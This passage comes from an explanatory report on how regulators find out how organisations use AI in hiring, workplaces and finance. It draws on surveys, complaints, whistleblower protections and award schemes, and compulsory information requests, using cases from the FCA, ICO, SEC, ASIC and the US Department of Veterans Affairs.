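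The most useful result for a regulator is that only 40% of people Yonder surveyed knew they would have no formal route to complain if investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot went wrong. Another 39% did not know either way, and 21% wrongly believed they would have at least one route. Among people who used AI for their finances, 41% wrongly believed this. Some of these people would presumably complain to a body that has to turn them away.

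This result doesn't show whether people know their rights when a bank's own software refuses them a loan. The FCA could find out by asking the same panel about that situation. The survey can be used to estimate how consumers use AI and what they believe about redress, but not how many customers have been affected by firms' use of AI.

### What workers see and what managers report

Employees are better placed than customers or job applicants to notice AI. They use the same systems every day, can compare experiences with colleagues, and sometimes take instructions directly from the software. Much of the research covers algorithmic management, the use of software, with or without AI, to do all or part of a manager's job, such as allocating shifts or assessing performance.

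*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey by the European Commission's research service. Interviewers rang randomly generated mobile numbers in all 27 EU countries and spoke to 70,316 people of working age in late 2024 and early 2025. Of those in work, 24% said a device automatically allocated their shifts, 21% said one automatically allocated their tasks, and 12% said software ranked them against their colleagues.

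Managers gave much higher figures than workers. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries and found that 90% of firms in the United States used algorithmic management, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The choice of countries does not explain the gap, because in the workers' survey the share of workers whose shifts were allocated automatically in the same four European countries ranged from 20% in Italy to 32% in Spain.

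Much of the gap comes from definitions. The OECD counted a firm if it had at least one of 15 kinds of tool, including software that only records working time. The Commission's researchers counted such recording separately, as digital monitoring, and 37% of workers reported it for their hours. They classed 39% of workers as having neither monitoring nor algorithmic management, so about 60% had at least one, which is much closer to the OECD's 79%.

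The two surveys also differ in whether they count firms or workers, so their figures can be far apart and both be correct. If eight of ten firms with 100 employees each use scheduling software, but only for the 30 employees at each firm who work shifts, then 80% of the firms use algorithmic management but only 24% of the workers (240 of 1,000) are subject to it.

Managers and workers also miss different things. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) describes the OECD's sample as more than 6,000 firms, so apparently one manager answered for each. A mid-level manager may not know about software that the personnel department uses. Workers see what the software tells them but not how it works. If a shift appears on their phone, they may not be able to tell whether software chose it or a manager chose it and sent it through an app. Scores that only managers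 see would not show up in workers' answers.

Rewards are probably more common than penalties, since both surveys found this despite their differences. Across the OECD's countries, 23% of firms used software to reward good performance and 14% to penalise poor performance. In the workers' survey, 13% said they received automatic points or prizes, and 7% said software could cancel their shifts if their rating fell too low. Both penalty figures may be too low, because managers may not want to report penalties and workers may not learn of them until they lose a shift.

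Workers notice more when the software is their main contact with the company. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, surveyed people in 15 countries who find work through online platforms and received almost 4,000 responses. About 78% said the platform tracked their time, roughly twice the share of EU workers whose hours are digitally monitored. Platforms probably do track people more, but their workers can also see it more easily.

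Even a large survey can be too small for a regulator interested in one industry. The Commission's sample included only 69 call-centre workers, which would give a margin of error of about 12 points on a result near 50%. A labour inspectorate could do better by surveying call-centre staff directly, perhaps through unions, though it would then have to allow for differences between union members and other staff.

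### Why there are so few complaints

People complain about AI only if it has affected them, they know or suspect that it was used, and they think complaining is worth the trouble. Suppose AI screens 3,000 job applicants. If 20% of them know or suspect this, 600 people could complain. If 5% of those people do, the regulator receives 30 complaints, or one for every 100 people screened.

The number of complaints depends as much on what employers tell applicants as on how they use AI:

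| Situation (5% of those who know complain) | Screened by AI | Know about it | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% screened, 20% of them know | 3,000 | 600 | 30 |
| 60% screened, 10% of them know | 6,000 | 600 | 30 |
| 30% screened, all of them know | 3,000 | 3,000 | 150 |
| 15% screened, all of them know | 1,500 | 1,500 | 75 |

Employers can double their use of AI screening without drawing more complaints if applicants know less about it. If they halve their use and start telling everyone about it, complaints more than double. A regulator that ranks employers by complaints may therefore investigate those that are most open about using AI. After a new duty to inform people takes effect, a rise in complaints may mean the notices are working.

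Some complaints will also be mistaken. The jobseekers in the focus groups assumed that ADM was widespread and treated ordinary emails as signs of it. If one in ten of the 7,000 unscreened applicants wrongly suspects AI, and 5% of those complain, the regulator receives 35 mistaken complaints on top of the 30 justified ones.

The ICO tells jobseekers how to report a concern, but when it announced the results of its hiring inquiry it did not say how many people had reported one. A total would be hard to interpret anyway, as with the two complaints about hiring tools that New York received in two years. It would be more useful to publish the number of complaints about automated decisions, the share in which the organisation had told the person about the automation, and the share in which the regulator confirmed it.

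To turn complaints into an estimate of AI use, a regulator needs to know what share of affected people are aware of it. It could ask a cooperative employer to send a short questionnaire to applicants its software is known to have screened. If 200 reply and 40 of them knew, the awareness rate is about 20%, with a margin of error from 14% to 26%. Thirty complaints would then imply that between about 2,300 and 4,300 people were screened, if exactly 5% of those who know complain. If only 2.5% do, both figures double. The range would be wider still if applicants who knew about the software were more likely to return the questionnaire.

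Complaints are most useful as leads. One rejected applicant with a dated email and a screenshot can give a regulator enough to write to the employer. Many useful complaints won't mention AI, because the person doesn't suspect it was used. Staff can search for signs of automation instead, such as a rejection within minutes, a refusal that nobody could explain, or a failed attempt to speak to a person. If complaints about several employers describe the same online test, the regulator has a reason to approach the company that sells it.

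### Questions about events

Surveys of affected people are more useful when they ask about things people can observe. Few job applicants can say whether an employer treated them fairly or used automated decision-making (ADM), but most can say whether and when they received an email.

| Instead of asking | Ask |
|---|---|
| Do employers use AI too much? | The last time you applied for a job, were you told that software would score or rank your application? |
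| Was the decision automated? | How long after you applied did the rejection arrive: minutes, hours, days or longer? |
| Was the process fair? | Did the employer give you a reason for rejecting you? |
| Do you trust human oversight? | Did you ask for a person to look at your application again, and what happened? |
| Are you worried about monitoring at work? | In the last 12 months, has your employer told you that it records what you do on your computer? |

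Specific questions also help people remember. In a 2022 pilot of the Commission's survey in Germany and Spain, around a third of workers said they used no digital tools at work. The full survey asked about tools used in the last 12 months, and only about 8% said they used none. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues think the new wording explains most of the difference.

The order of the questions also matters. In the Commission's survey, interviewers asked only workers who had already reported digital monitoring whether their employer had informed them of it. This leaves out people who are monitored without knowing it. Suppose an employer monitors 100 workers, 60 of them know, and 45 of those 60 learned it from the employer. The survey would show that the employer had informed 75% of monitored workers, when the true figure is 45%. Asking everyone "has your employer told you about any monitoring?"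 would include those who don't know, though some people who answer no could be workers who aren't monitored.

People forget notices and skip long documents, so someone who answers "no, I was not told" may still have been sent a notice. The form should offer "I don't remember" as an answer and ask whether the person still has the advert, the emails or the privacy notice. If the employer can show that it sent the notice but most applicants don't remember it, the regulator should ask to see where in the application it appeared.

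## Reports from whistleblowers

A recruiter who uses a scoring tool every day knows whether anyone opens the low-scoring applications. Rejected applicants cannot see this, and the company's own lawyers may be wrong about it. The recruiter can tell a regulator about the practice without the company's cooperation.

### From the insider's decision to the closing letter

Before reporting a practice, an insider has to notice it, think it wrong, know of a body that handles such reports, and decide that the risk is worth taking. A recruiter who believes an AI hiring tool picks the best candidates will see nothing to report. A data scientist may know that the tool is weak but not that recruiters follow its recommendations without checking them.

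Many insiders tell a manager first. The employer may then fix the problem without the regulator ever hearing of it, or ignore the complaint. In the EU, organisations with 50 or more employees must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers can also report directly to the authorities, according to Koivula and Koch's guide to the EU rules.

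Reports can also go to the wrong body. A biased hiring tool might concern the data protection regulator, the equality body or the labour inspectorate, and an insider may not know which. Ireland has a Protected Disclosures Commissioner, whose job is to send reports to the most appropriate organisation, according to *Protected Disclosures Commissioner publishes annual report for 2025*, from the commissioner's office (OPDC). Even in Ireland, no regulator had been given responsibility for reports about AI when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide.

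The regulator's staff decide which reports to pursue by checking whether the matter is within their remit, whether the harm is continuing and whether they can verify the details. A useful report on a hiring tool names the product and the hiring round, describes what recruiters do with low scores, and explains how the whistleblower knows this. It doesn't need to include applicants' CVs, because the regulator can get those from the employer and an insider who takes them may break the law.

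Regulators often need to ask whistleblowers follow-up questions. According to the FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026), 68% of its whistleblowers gave contact details. The FCA may have no way to question the people who made the other reports, about 440 that year.

Regulators need to take care not to expose a whistleblower when they check a report. Suppose only three people at a company know that nobody opens applications scoring below 40. If the regulator asked about that exact cut-off, the employer would know that one of the three had talked. The regulator could instead send ten employers, including this one, the same routine questions about score bands and ask each for its system's log. If the log shows that recruiters opened six of the 900 applications below 40, the regulator has evidence that does not depend on the whistleblower and never has to mention that there was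 one. Answering takes the other nine employers time, but their replies are useful too.

The regulator can keep the whistleblower's name confidential, but it usually can't stop the employer from guessing it. In the UK, a worker who loses a job over a report has to bring a claim in an employment tribunal, which may take years.

The FCA writes to the whistleblower when it closes a case. These letters can be vague because regulators are often not allowed to reveal what a firm told them. A whistleblower who learns nothing useful may not report again, and may discourage colleagues from reporting.

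### Whose staff the law protects

UK law protects workers who report wrongdoing at any kind of employer, whether it developed its AI or bought it. The ICO, the FCA and the UK tax authority, HMRC, are "prescribed persons", official bodies to which workers can report wrongdoing with legal protection. HMRC's *Whistleblowing* (2026) sets out the main test. Workers must reasonably believe that they are acting in the public interest and that the report concerns a listed kind of wrongdoing, such as a crime or a breach of a legal duty. To be protected when they report to a prescribed person, they must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and within that body's remit.

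A recruiter who tells the ICO that an employer automatically rejects applicants without the legal safeguards should pass this test, but one who reports a lawful tool because it seems unkind probably won't.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a wider group, including job applicants, suppliers, shareholders and relatives who might suffer retaliation. An employer who dismisses or demotes someone who has made a report has to prove that the report was not the reason. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act. Koivula and Koch warned that some countries might be late adding the Act to their national whistleblowing laws.

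The AI Act places duties on deployers as well as providers, so the directive protects staff of both. For example, a warehouse worker could report an employer that uses software to infer employees' emotions, which the Act bans at work except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's main duties on employers that use hiring tools do not apply yet, so a recruiter would do better to report a breach of data protection law, which the directive already covered.

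The AI Office's own reporting channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, is only for people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose AI models, or of other systems that the office oversees. They can report anonymously in any EU language, and a secure inbox lets the office ask them questions without learning who they are. The office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 whether it has the power to handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A bank employee worried about how the bank uses a chatbot would normally have to go to a national authority, which may not offer a secure inbox.

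The United States has no single whistleblower law. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but protection for private-sector workers generally depends on the type of wrongdoing they report. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that this leaves out many AI risks that are not yet illegal. The three proposals they describe, all then before Congress, were a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill, and a broader draft called the Great American AI Act.

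Senator Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a US Senate bill, would cover staff at organisations that deploy AI, because it applies to the use of AI as well as its development and defines an employer as almost anyone in business who pays a worker. It would also cover contractors, and a worker who won a case would get the job back and double the lost pay. The bill excludes common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors, so a court might have to decide whether a personnel package with a scoring feature counts as one. Unfairly rejecting applicants does not endanger public safety, public health or national security, so to be protected, a recruiter who reported it would have to point to a breach of federal law, such as the law on age discrimination.

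California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies only to "frontier developers", companies that train the most powerful models. It protects employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, named only two known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI.

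SB 53 therefore does not protect employees of Californian banks or hospitals, but the state's general whistleblower law does. LawAI explains that this law protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal. It does not protect contractors, so a recruiter hired through an agency could have less protection than a permanent colleague for reporting the same thing.

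| Law or channel | Staff of an organisation that only uses AI | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| UK whistleblowing law | Covered | Crimes, breaches of legal duties and other listed wrongdoing |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Covered | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, now including the AI Act |
| EU AI Office's tool | Generally outside its scope | Breaches by providers that the office oversees |
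| California's general law | Employees covered, contractors not | Breaches of the law |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 at frontier developers |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Covered | Breaches of federal law involving AI, and serious dangers to the public |

### Annual counts and rewards

The FCA received 1,375 whistleblowing reports in 2025/26, 22% more than the year before. It closed 1,252 cases and took significant action, such as enforcement or restricting what a firm may do, in 59 of them (5%). In another 464 (37%) it took lesser steps, such as visiting the firm or asking it for information. Another 662 (53%) informed its work without leading to direct action. The remaining 67 showed no harm, duplicated other reports, were outside its remit or had too little detail.

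The split between significant and lesser action may not mean much. Finance Magnates' *FCA Takes Significant Action in 56 Whistleblowing Cases, Up Sevenfold* describes a later quarter in which the FCA reported nearly as many cases of significant action as in the whole of 2025/26. Yet the two kinds of action together made up 43% of closed cases, slightly less than a year earlier. The FCA may have become tougher, or it may have changed how it classifies cases. It also doesn't link outcomes to types of allegation, so an insider worried about an algorithm cannot look up how such reports usually end.

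The ICO received 252 disclosures about outside organisations in 2023/24, up from 225, according to its *Whistleblowing disclosures*. That is very few for a regulator whose remit covers nearly every organisation in the UK that handles personal data.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, receives far more. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips, although two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases where their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. In 2025 it awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, an average of about $1.25 million, and turned down 275.

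The programme has since become less generous. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of its 2026 financial year, according to Whistleblower Network News (*SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*). By August the total paid was slightly ahead of 2025, but the average award had fallen to a record low (Wang, 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*).

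Few people who report a deployer's use of AI could expect an SEC award, because the case has to involve securities law and a large penalty. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. An insider whose tip led to either fine would have earned no award because the penalties were too small. The FCA and the ICO don't pay for information. Priya Dave, a former FCA lawyer quoted in MoneyAge's *FCA receives 281 whistleblowing reports in Q4 2025*, thinks potential whistleblowers still face more risk than reward.

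None of these headline totals separates out reports about AI. The trend in reporting is also hard to interpret. UK workers have brought many more whistleblowing claims to employment tribunals, but experts quoted in *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports* (Hodge, 2026) disagree about why. Workers may trust the system more, companies may be behaving worse, or AI may have made complaints quicker to write.

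### What research on corporate fraud shows

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

Financial rewards made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. US law lets people sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money and keep a share of what it recovers, which makes reporting most profitable in health care. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. The study found no sign that the higher rewards produced more frivolous suits. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person had been fired, had left under pressure or had been given substantially different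 duties.

The sample contains only frauds that somebody discovered. To estimate the rest, the same researchers used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, in *How Pervasive is Corporate Fraud?* (2023). Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors and came under intense scrutiny, so frauds that would normally have stayed hidden were more likely to surface. If those clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, then

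share normally detected = (fraud found at other companies) / (fraud found at former Andersen clients)

"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" estimates that about one third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. The estimate is based on the extra scrutiny that Arthur Andersen's former clients received after the auditor collapsed. That scrutiny surely missed some frauds too, so the true share is probably lower. The paper also estimates that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year, with a range of 7% to 14%.

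Auditors, investors and journalists were watching these companies. Most hiring tools get no comparable scrutiny, so regulators probably hear about a smaller share of the problems. They could estimate that share in the same way. When a fault comes to light in one provider's product, a regulator could inspect all of its customers and a similar group of employers that use other products. If it found unlawful automated rejections at 12% of the customers, while its usual sources had revealed them at 3% of the other group, those sources would be finding about a quarter of the cases. The estimate would be wrong if that provider's customers were unusually careless.

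Andrew Call, Gerald Martin, Nathan Sharp and Jaron Wilde (2018) matched employees' whistleblowing allegations with US enforcement actions over misleading company accounts. When a whistleblower was involved, the authorities started proceedings sooner, firms and staff paid larger penalties, and executives received longer prison sentences. Insiders may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would bring heavier penalties anyway. But the SEC's annual report describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions, identified witnesses and documents, and saved staff a great deal of time.

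### An insider at the Department of Veterans Affairs

In October 2020 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hired a technology specialist to help shorten the wait for decisions on disability benefits. The VA was using an AI tool to classify claims, which it said would cut three to five days from each decision and save $1.5 million in labour costs. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) describes what followed, according to the specialist's legal case.

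His first tests suggested that the tool made wrong predictions, and he told his supervisor in March 2021. He then analysed 716,000 claims and found that the tool slowed decisions by five days on average, and by nine weeks for complicated claims. The VA approved a blog post he wrote about the problems. It then released a new version of the tool with the same classifier, and he complained to the chief technology officer. In July the VA withdrew the tool because the model "likely does not reduce Veteran benefit decision wait times". The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer had recommended ending the specialist's contract, and the specialist was removed that month.

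In September 2026, more than five years later, a federal appeals court ruled that his allegations were detailed enough for a hearing. No court has yet decided whether they are true or whether he lost his job because of them, but the VA's reason for withdrawing the tool supports his main point, that it wasn't saving time.

He raised his concerns inside the department, and no outside regulator was involved. But if a regulator had written to the VA in early 2021, officials would probably have given it the estimate of three to five days saved, which they believed. It might then have heard that the VA had released a new version, which would suggest that the problem was fixed. Only someone with access to the claims records and the software could show that the tool was slower and that its classifier had not changed.

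Insiders can also reveal that human review is cursory. In March 2023 ProPublica reported on the US health insurer Cigna, using internal documents and interviews with former employees. It reported that Cigna's software flagged claims for treatments that were not on an approved list for the diagnosis, and company doctors signed off the denials in batches. The doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. An insurer working this way could truthfully tell a regulator that a doctor signs every denial.

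### Why hearing nothing proves little

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 employers reject low-scoring applicants without anyone looking at their applications, and that ten people at each of those employers know this. If each of the ten has a 1% chance of reporting it each year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. On average, the regulator would learn of about 19 of the 200 employers in a year.

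Suppose also that 1% of the other 800 employers are reported by mistake or out of malice, which adds eight. The regulator then has reports about 27 employers and none about the remaining 973, of which 181 are rejecting people unseen. The chance that a given employer was doing this was 20% before any reports came in, and it is still about 19% for an employer that nobody has reported.

A report is more likely when more people know about a practice. If each insider independently has a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 63% with 100 insiders and 2% with two. Large employers will therefore produce more reports even if they behave no worse. An employer that has replaced most of its recruiters with software will produce fewer, because fewer people are left to notice what the software does.

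Reports come mainly from people who understand the system well enough to see a fault and who think it is wrong. Recruiters who wrongly believe that their tool only supports human decisions, as some employers in the ICO's hiring inquiry did, will not think to report it. Regulators will hear about faults that take technical skill to find, such as a model scoring one ethnic group too low, mostly from organisations that employ data scientists.

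### False and self-interested reports

In the example, 19 of the 27 reports are right. A regulator that accused all 27 employers would be wrong about eight, so it has to test each report.

A reporter's motives are a poor guide to whether a report is true. Someone facing dismissal may be reporting a real fault that they kept quiet about for years to protect their job. UK law no longer requires whistleblowers to act in good faith to be protected, although a tribunal can cut their compensation by up to a quarter for a report not made in good faith. The EU directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported, even if it was wrong, and requires member states to penalise those who knowingly report falsehoods.

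A whistleblower's direct observations are more useful to a regulator than their motives. The regulator can ask what they witnessed, what they heard from colleagues, and which records would prove them wrong. A recruiter who sees nobody in her office read low-scoring applications may report that nobody reads them, when a team in another city does so overnight. The regulator could check this in the system's log. Two reports of the same practice are weaker confirmation if both people heard about it in the same meeting.

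Rewards require further checks. The SEC refuses awards for information that did not come from the claimant's own knowledge or analysis, that arrived only after the authorities had asked for it, or that its investigators never used. It can permanently ban people who make three or more frivolous claims, and it barred five people in 2025. Because an award is a share of the penalty, an insider could gain by waiting while the harm grows. At 30%, the award rises from $600,000 on a $2 million penalty to $3 million on a $10 million penalty. The SEC counters this by reducing awards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in 2025.

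It also reduced four awards because the whistleblower had taken part in the wrongdoing or profited from it. With AI, the person who knows most may be the one who set the cut-off score or clicked "reject all". That person has reason to blame the software or a manager, so the regulator should check any such claim against the settings history, which normally records who changed the score and when. If the regulator punishes everyone who admits a minor part in the practice, it will hear only from people who took no part in it.

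## What changes when answers are required

Financial supervisors depend less on insiders than most regulators do, because the firms they license have to answer their questions. In the UK, Principle 11 of the FCA's rulebook requires a firm to deal with its regulators "in an open and cooperative way" and to tell the FCA anything of which the regulator "would reasonably expect notice", even if the FCA has not asked. In 2013 the FCA's predecessor fined the insurance group Prudential £30 million for not telling it early enough about a plan to buy the Asian insurer AIA. Senior managers owe a similar duty personally, and the FCA can act against them after they have changed jobs.

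When a regulator requires answers, silence is itself a breach, so a firm that hides a fault risks one penalty for the fault and another for hiding it.

But the firm still has to judge what the FCA would expect to hear. A bank whose credit model has wrongly refused thousands of loans should know that it has to report this, but a bank that has bought a new model and noticed nothing wrong can reasonably think it has nothing to report. The FCA therefore learns more from Principle 11 about failures than about how firms ordinarily use AI, and it hears nothing from a firm that misunderstands its own tool.

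### Formal requests, expert reviews and secrecy

Section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the FCA require a firm to provide specified information or documents by a set date. A firm that refuses risks being held in contempt of court, and knowingly giving a false answer is a crime.

Neither threat helps if the firm doesn't know the answer. A bank that has never tested its credit model for bias can truthfully say so. In such cases the FCA can use section 166 of the Act to require a skilled person review, in which an independent expert examines the firm and reports to the FCA. The FCA appoints or approves the expert, and the firm pays. Companies that supply services to the firm must give the expert reasonable help, so a review can extend to the software company behind a bank's model. These reviews are slow and expensive, and each covers only one firm.

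FCA staff commit an offence if they pass on confidential information about a firm without consent, except in cases the law lists, such as sharing it with certain other authorities. The protection is the same whether the firm volunteered the information or the FCA demanded it. It does not cover summaries that identify nobody, so the FCA can publish totals. American law goes further in one respect by letting a bank withhold its lawyers' advice from people who sue it, even after showing that advice to an examiner. These rules make it less risky for firms to be candid, but a customer who was refused a loan because of a faulty model cannot find out what the supervisor knows about it.

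Data protection regulators have similar powers but use them less routinely. The ICO can require any organisation that handles personal data to provide information the ICO reasonably needs to do its job, and it can serve this information notice without first suspecting a breach. The recipient normally has 28 days to appeal before it must answer, and it can withhold legal advice. Ignoring the notice can lead to a fine, and lying in reply is an offence. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets the ICO require an organisation to commission an expert report, much as the FCA can.

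### The same regulator, with and without compulsion

In February 2024 the FCA sent a survey on non-financial misconduct, such as bullying, discrimination and sexual harassment, to every firm in four groups of wholesale financial businesses. It was a formal section 165 request, which firms must answer (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA publishes results of survey on non-financial misconduct*, 2024). The FCA reports that 984 of the 1,028 firms (96%) replied. About 35% of the firms approached replied to the first voluntary survey on machine learning, in 2019.

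The survey also covered information that firms had no standing duty to report. *Digging deeper on non-financial misconduct*, by Slaughter and May, a law firm that advised clients on the letter, notes that the FCA asked about unproven allegations and incidents below its usual reporting thresholds.

The FCA's *Information on non-financial misconduct surveys* (2024), a reply to a freedom of information request, shows that a quarter of firms missed the deadline even though they were required to answer.

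| Type of firm | Had to reply | Met the deadline | Replied in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| London market insurers | 197 | 166 (84%) | 185 (94%) |
| London market intermediaries | 382 | 298 (78%) | 357 (93%) |
| Wholesale banks | 181 | 121 (67%) | 181 (100%) |
| Wholesale brokers | 268 | 182 (68%) | 261 (97%) |
| All | 1,028 | 767 (75%) | 984 (96%) |

The banks were among the latest to reply and the only group to reply in full. They also made 29 of the 36 requests for more time, perhaps because they had far more staff and incidents to count. A regulator that stopped collecting replies at the deadline would have missed a third of the banks, so it needs to budget for chasing late replies to a compulsory survey.

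A high response rate makes the results much easier to use. In the misconduct survey, 38% of the firms that replied said that neither their board nor a board committee received information about such misconduct. That figure would be 36% if none of the 44 missing firms were in the same position, and 41% if all of them were. The same calculation for the 2019 survey gives a range of 24% to 88% for the use of machine learning.

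The replies still depended on the quality of the firms' records and on how firms read the questions. Firms put 41% of incidents in the "other" category, including some cases of expenses abuse or poor performance that the FCA thought might not belong in the survey. Among London market insurers, at least five firms with 250 or more staff reported no incidents in three years. Large firms averaged 16.5 incidents per 1,000 employees over that time, so a firm of 250 would expect about four. If incidents occurred at random at that rate, such a firm would have about a 1 in 60 chance of having none. Insurers may have fewer incidents than banks, but weak recording is at least as likely an explanation. The FCA warned that a low number does not necessarily suggest a good environment, and that a high one may show that staff feel able to speak up.

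Nine American states, working through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, used their legal powers of examination to require car insurers to answer questions about AI, and published the results in 2022. Of 193 insurers, 88% used AI or machine learning, planned to, or were exploring it. Although the insurers had to answer, this figure doesn't show how many were using AI, because it also counts those that were only planning or exploring.

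### Twenty-three Australian licensees

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which licenses financial firms, took a middle course. For *Beware the gap* (2024), it collected details of AI uses affecting consumers from 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms, asked about their controls and requested supporting documents. Where a firm had many uses, ASIC chose which ones to examine in detail, so the firm could not present only its best examples. It then met 12 of the firms in June 2024.

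ASIC does not say in its account of the method whether it used formal powers. Licensed firms in Australia must by law give it reasonable assistance when it checks on them, so they were under more pressure to answer its questions than to accept a survey invitation, even if ASIC never served a notice.

The firms reported 624 uses of AI that were running or in development in December 2023. Eleven firms reported fewer than six each, including two that reported none, and three reported more than 100 each. ASIC had picked firms it thought likely to use AI, so these figures do not represent the industry.

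ASIC learned more from the documents than from the counts. One firm used a model from an outside supplier to predict which borrowers would default, and could refuse applicants because of their scores. About ten months after launch, a senior committee was told in an internal report that staff had developed the model with "limited understanding" of the supplier's platform, that key documentation was missing and that nobody could explain how the model scored an applicant. The firm went on using the model for several months before replacing it. Few firms would disclose such problems in reply to a letter, but ASIC found out because the committee paper already existed.

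Despite their duty to assist, firms did not specify the technique behind 13% of the uses then running, either because they thought it commercially sensitive or because their suppliers had not told them. One firm told ASIC that suppliers were "hesitant to provide details beyond standard marketing literature". Some large firms also listed several uses on a single line, so the total of 624 is probably too low. A regulator can prevent this undercounting by defining what counts as one use before it asks, for example one model applied to one kind of decision.

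ASIC did not test what happened to consumers, so it could report that only 12 of the 23 firms had AI policies that mentioned fairness or a related idea, but not whether customers of the other 11 fared worse.

### The charge of "wait and see"

In the UK, a parliamentary committee has criticised the regulators' preference for voluntary methods. On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, reported on AI in financial services. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the committee's main charge was that the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury were exposing the public and the financial system to potentially serious harm by taking a wait-and-see approach.

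The Committee received 84 written submissions, and letters from six AI and cloud companies. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the regulators told it that existing rules gave enough protection and that they dealt with problems as they arose. The Committee noted that the FCA's testing schemes reached only a small group of firms. It wanted practical guidance from the FCA by the end of 2026, stress tests designed for AI, and the designation of major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties", which would let the regulators demand information from those suppliers directly.

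The replies came out on 16 April. The Bank rejected the description "wait and see", pointing to its principles for managing model risk, its supervisors' plans to question firms about AI in 2026, and its contact with practitioners. The FCA cited a year of extensive engagement with the industry and its Supercharged Sandbox. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the Treasury was gathering evidence on the suppliers and expected to make its first designation decisions during the year. The FCA published its good practice paper in October, within the Committee's deadline.

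None of the recommendations listed there would require firms to report their AI use. The Committee's figure that more than 75% of firms use AI appears to come from the regulators' voluntary survey of 118 firms in 2024. A few months after the Committee's criticism, the regulators ran the next round, which was also voluntary, although the FCA had shown with the misconduct survey that it could get answers from nearly everyone.

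There is a reasonable case for keeping the survey voluntary, though it was stronger in 2019 than it is now. A compulsory questionnaire suits questions that the regulator already knows how to ask. When it doesn't know, many answers can end up under "other", as they did in the misconduct survey. Firms may also explain more to a regulator that is plainly trying to learn. But after four rounds, the regulators know which questions firms understand. They could use a notice to require a few hundred firms to answer five of those questions and leave the rest of the survey voluntary.

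### A duty that depends on the employer's own judgement

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless they have had it audited for bias and given the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Yet for *Null Compliance*, students searched the websites of 391 employers and found published audits from only 18.

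The city's rules explain much of this. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets the score overrule a human's conclusion. Two employers can therefore use identical software but have different duties, depending on how each describes its process. Outsiders cannot check the description, so a missing audit report does not prove a breach. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation. Employers in the ICO's hiring inquiry misjudged a very similar question about human involvement, even though they faced no penalty for admitting that they were covered.

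Publishing can also be worse for an employer than staying silent. The audits compare how often a tool favours different groups. If it passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.5, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem worth investigating. Local Law 144 allows any ratio as long as the employer publishes it, but a rejected applicant could use a low ratio as evidence in court.

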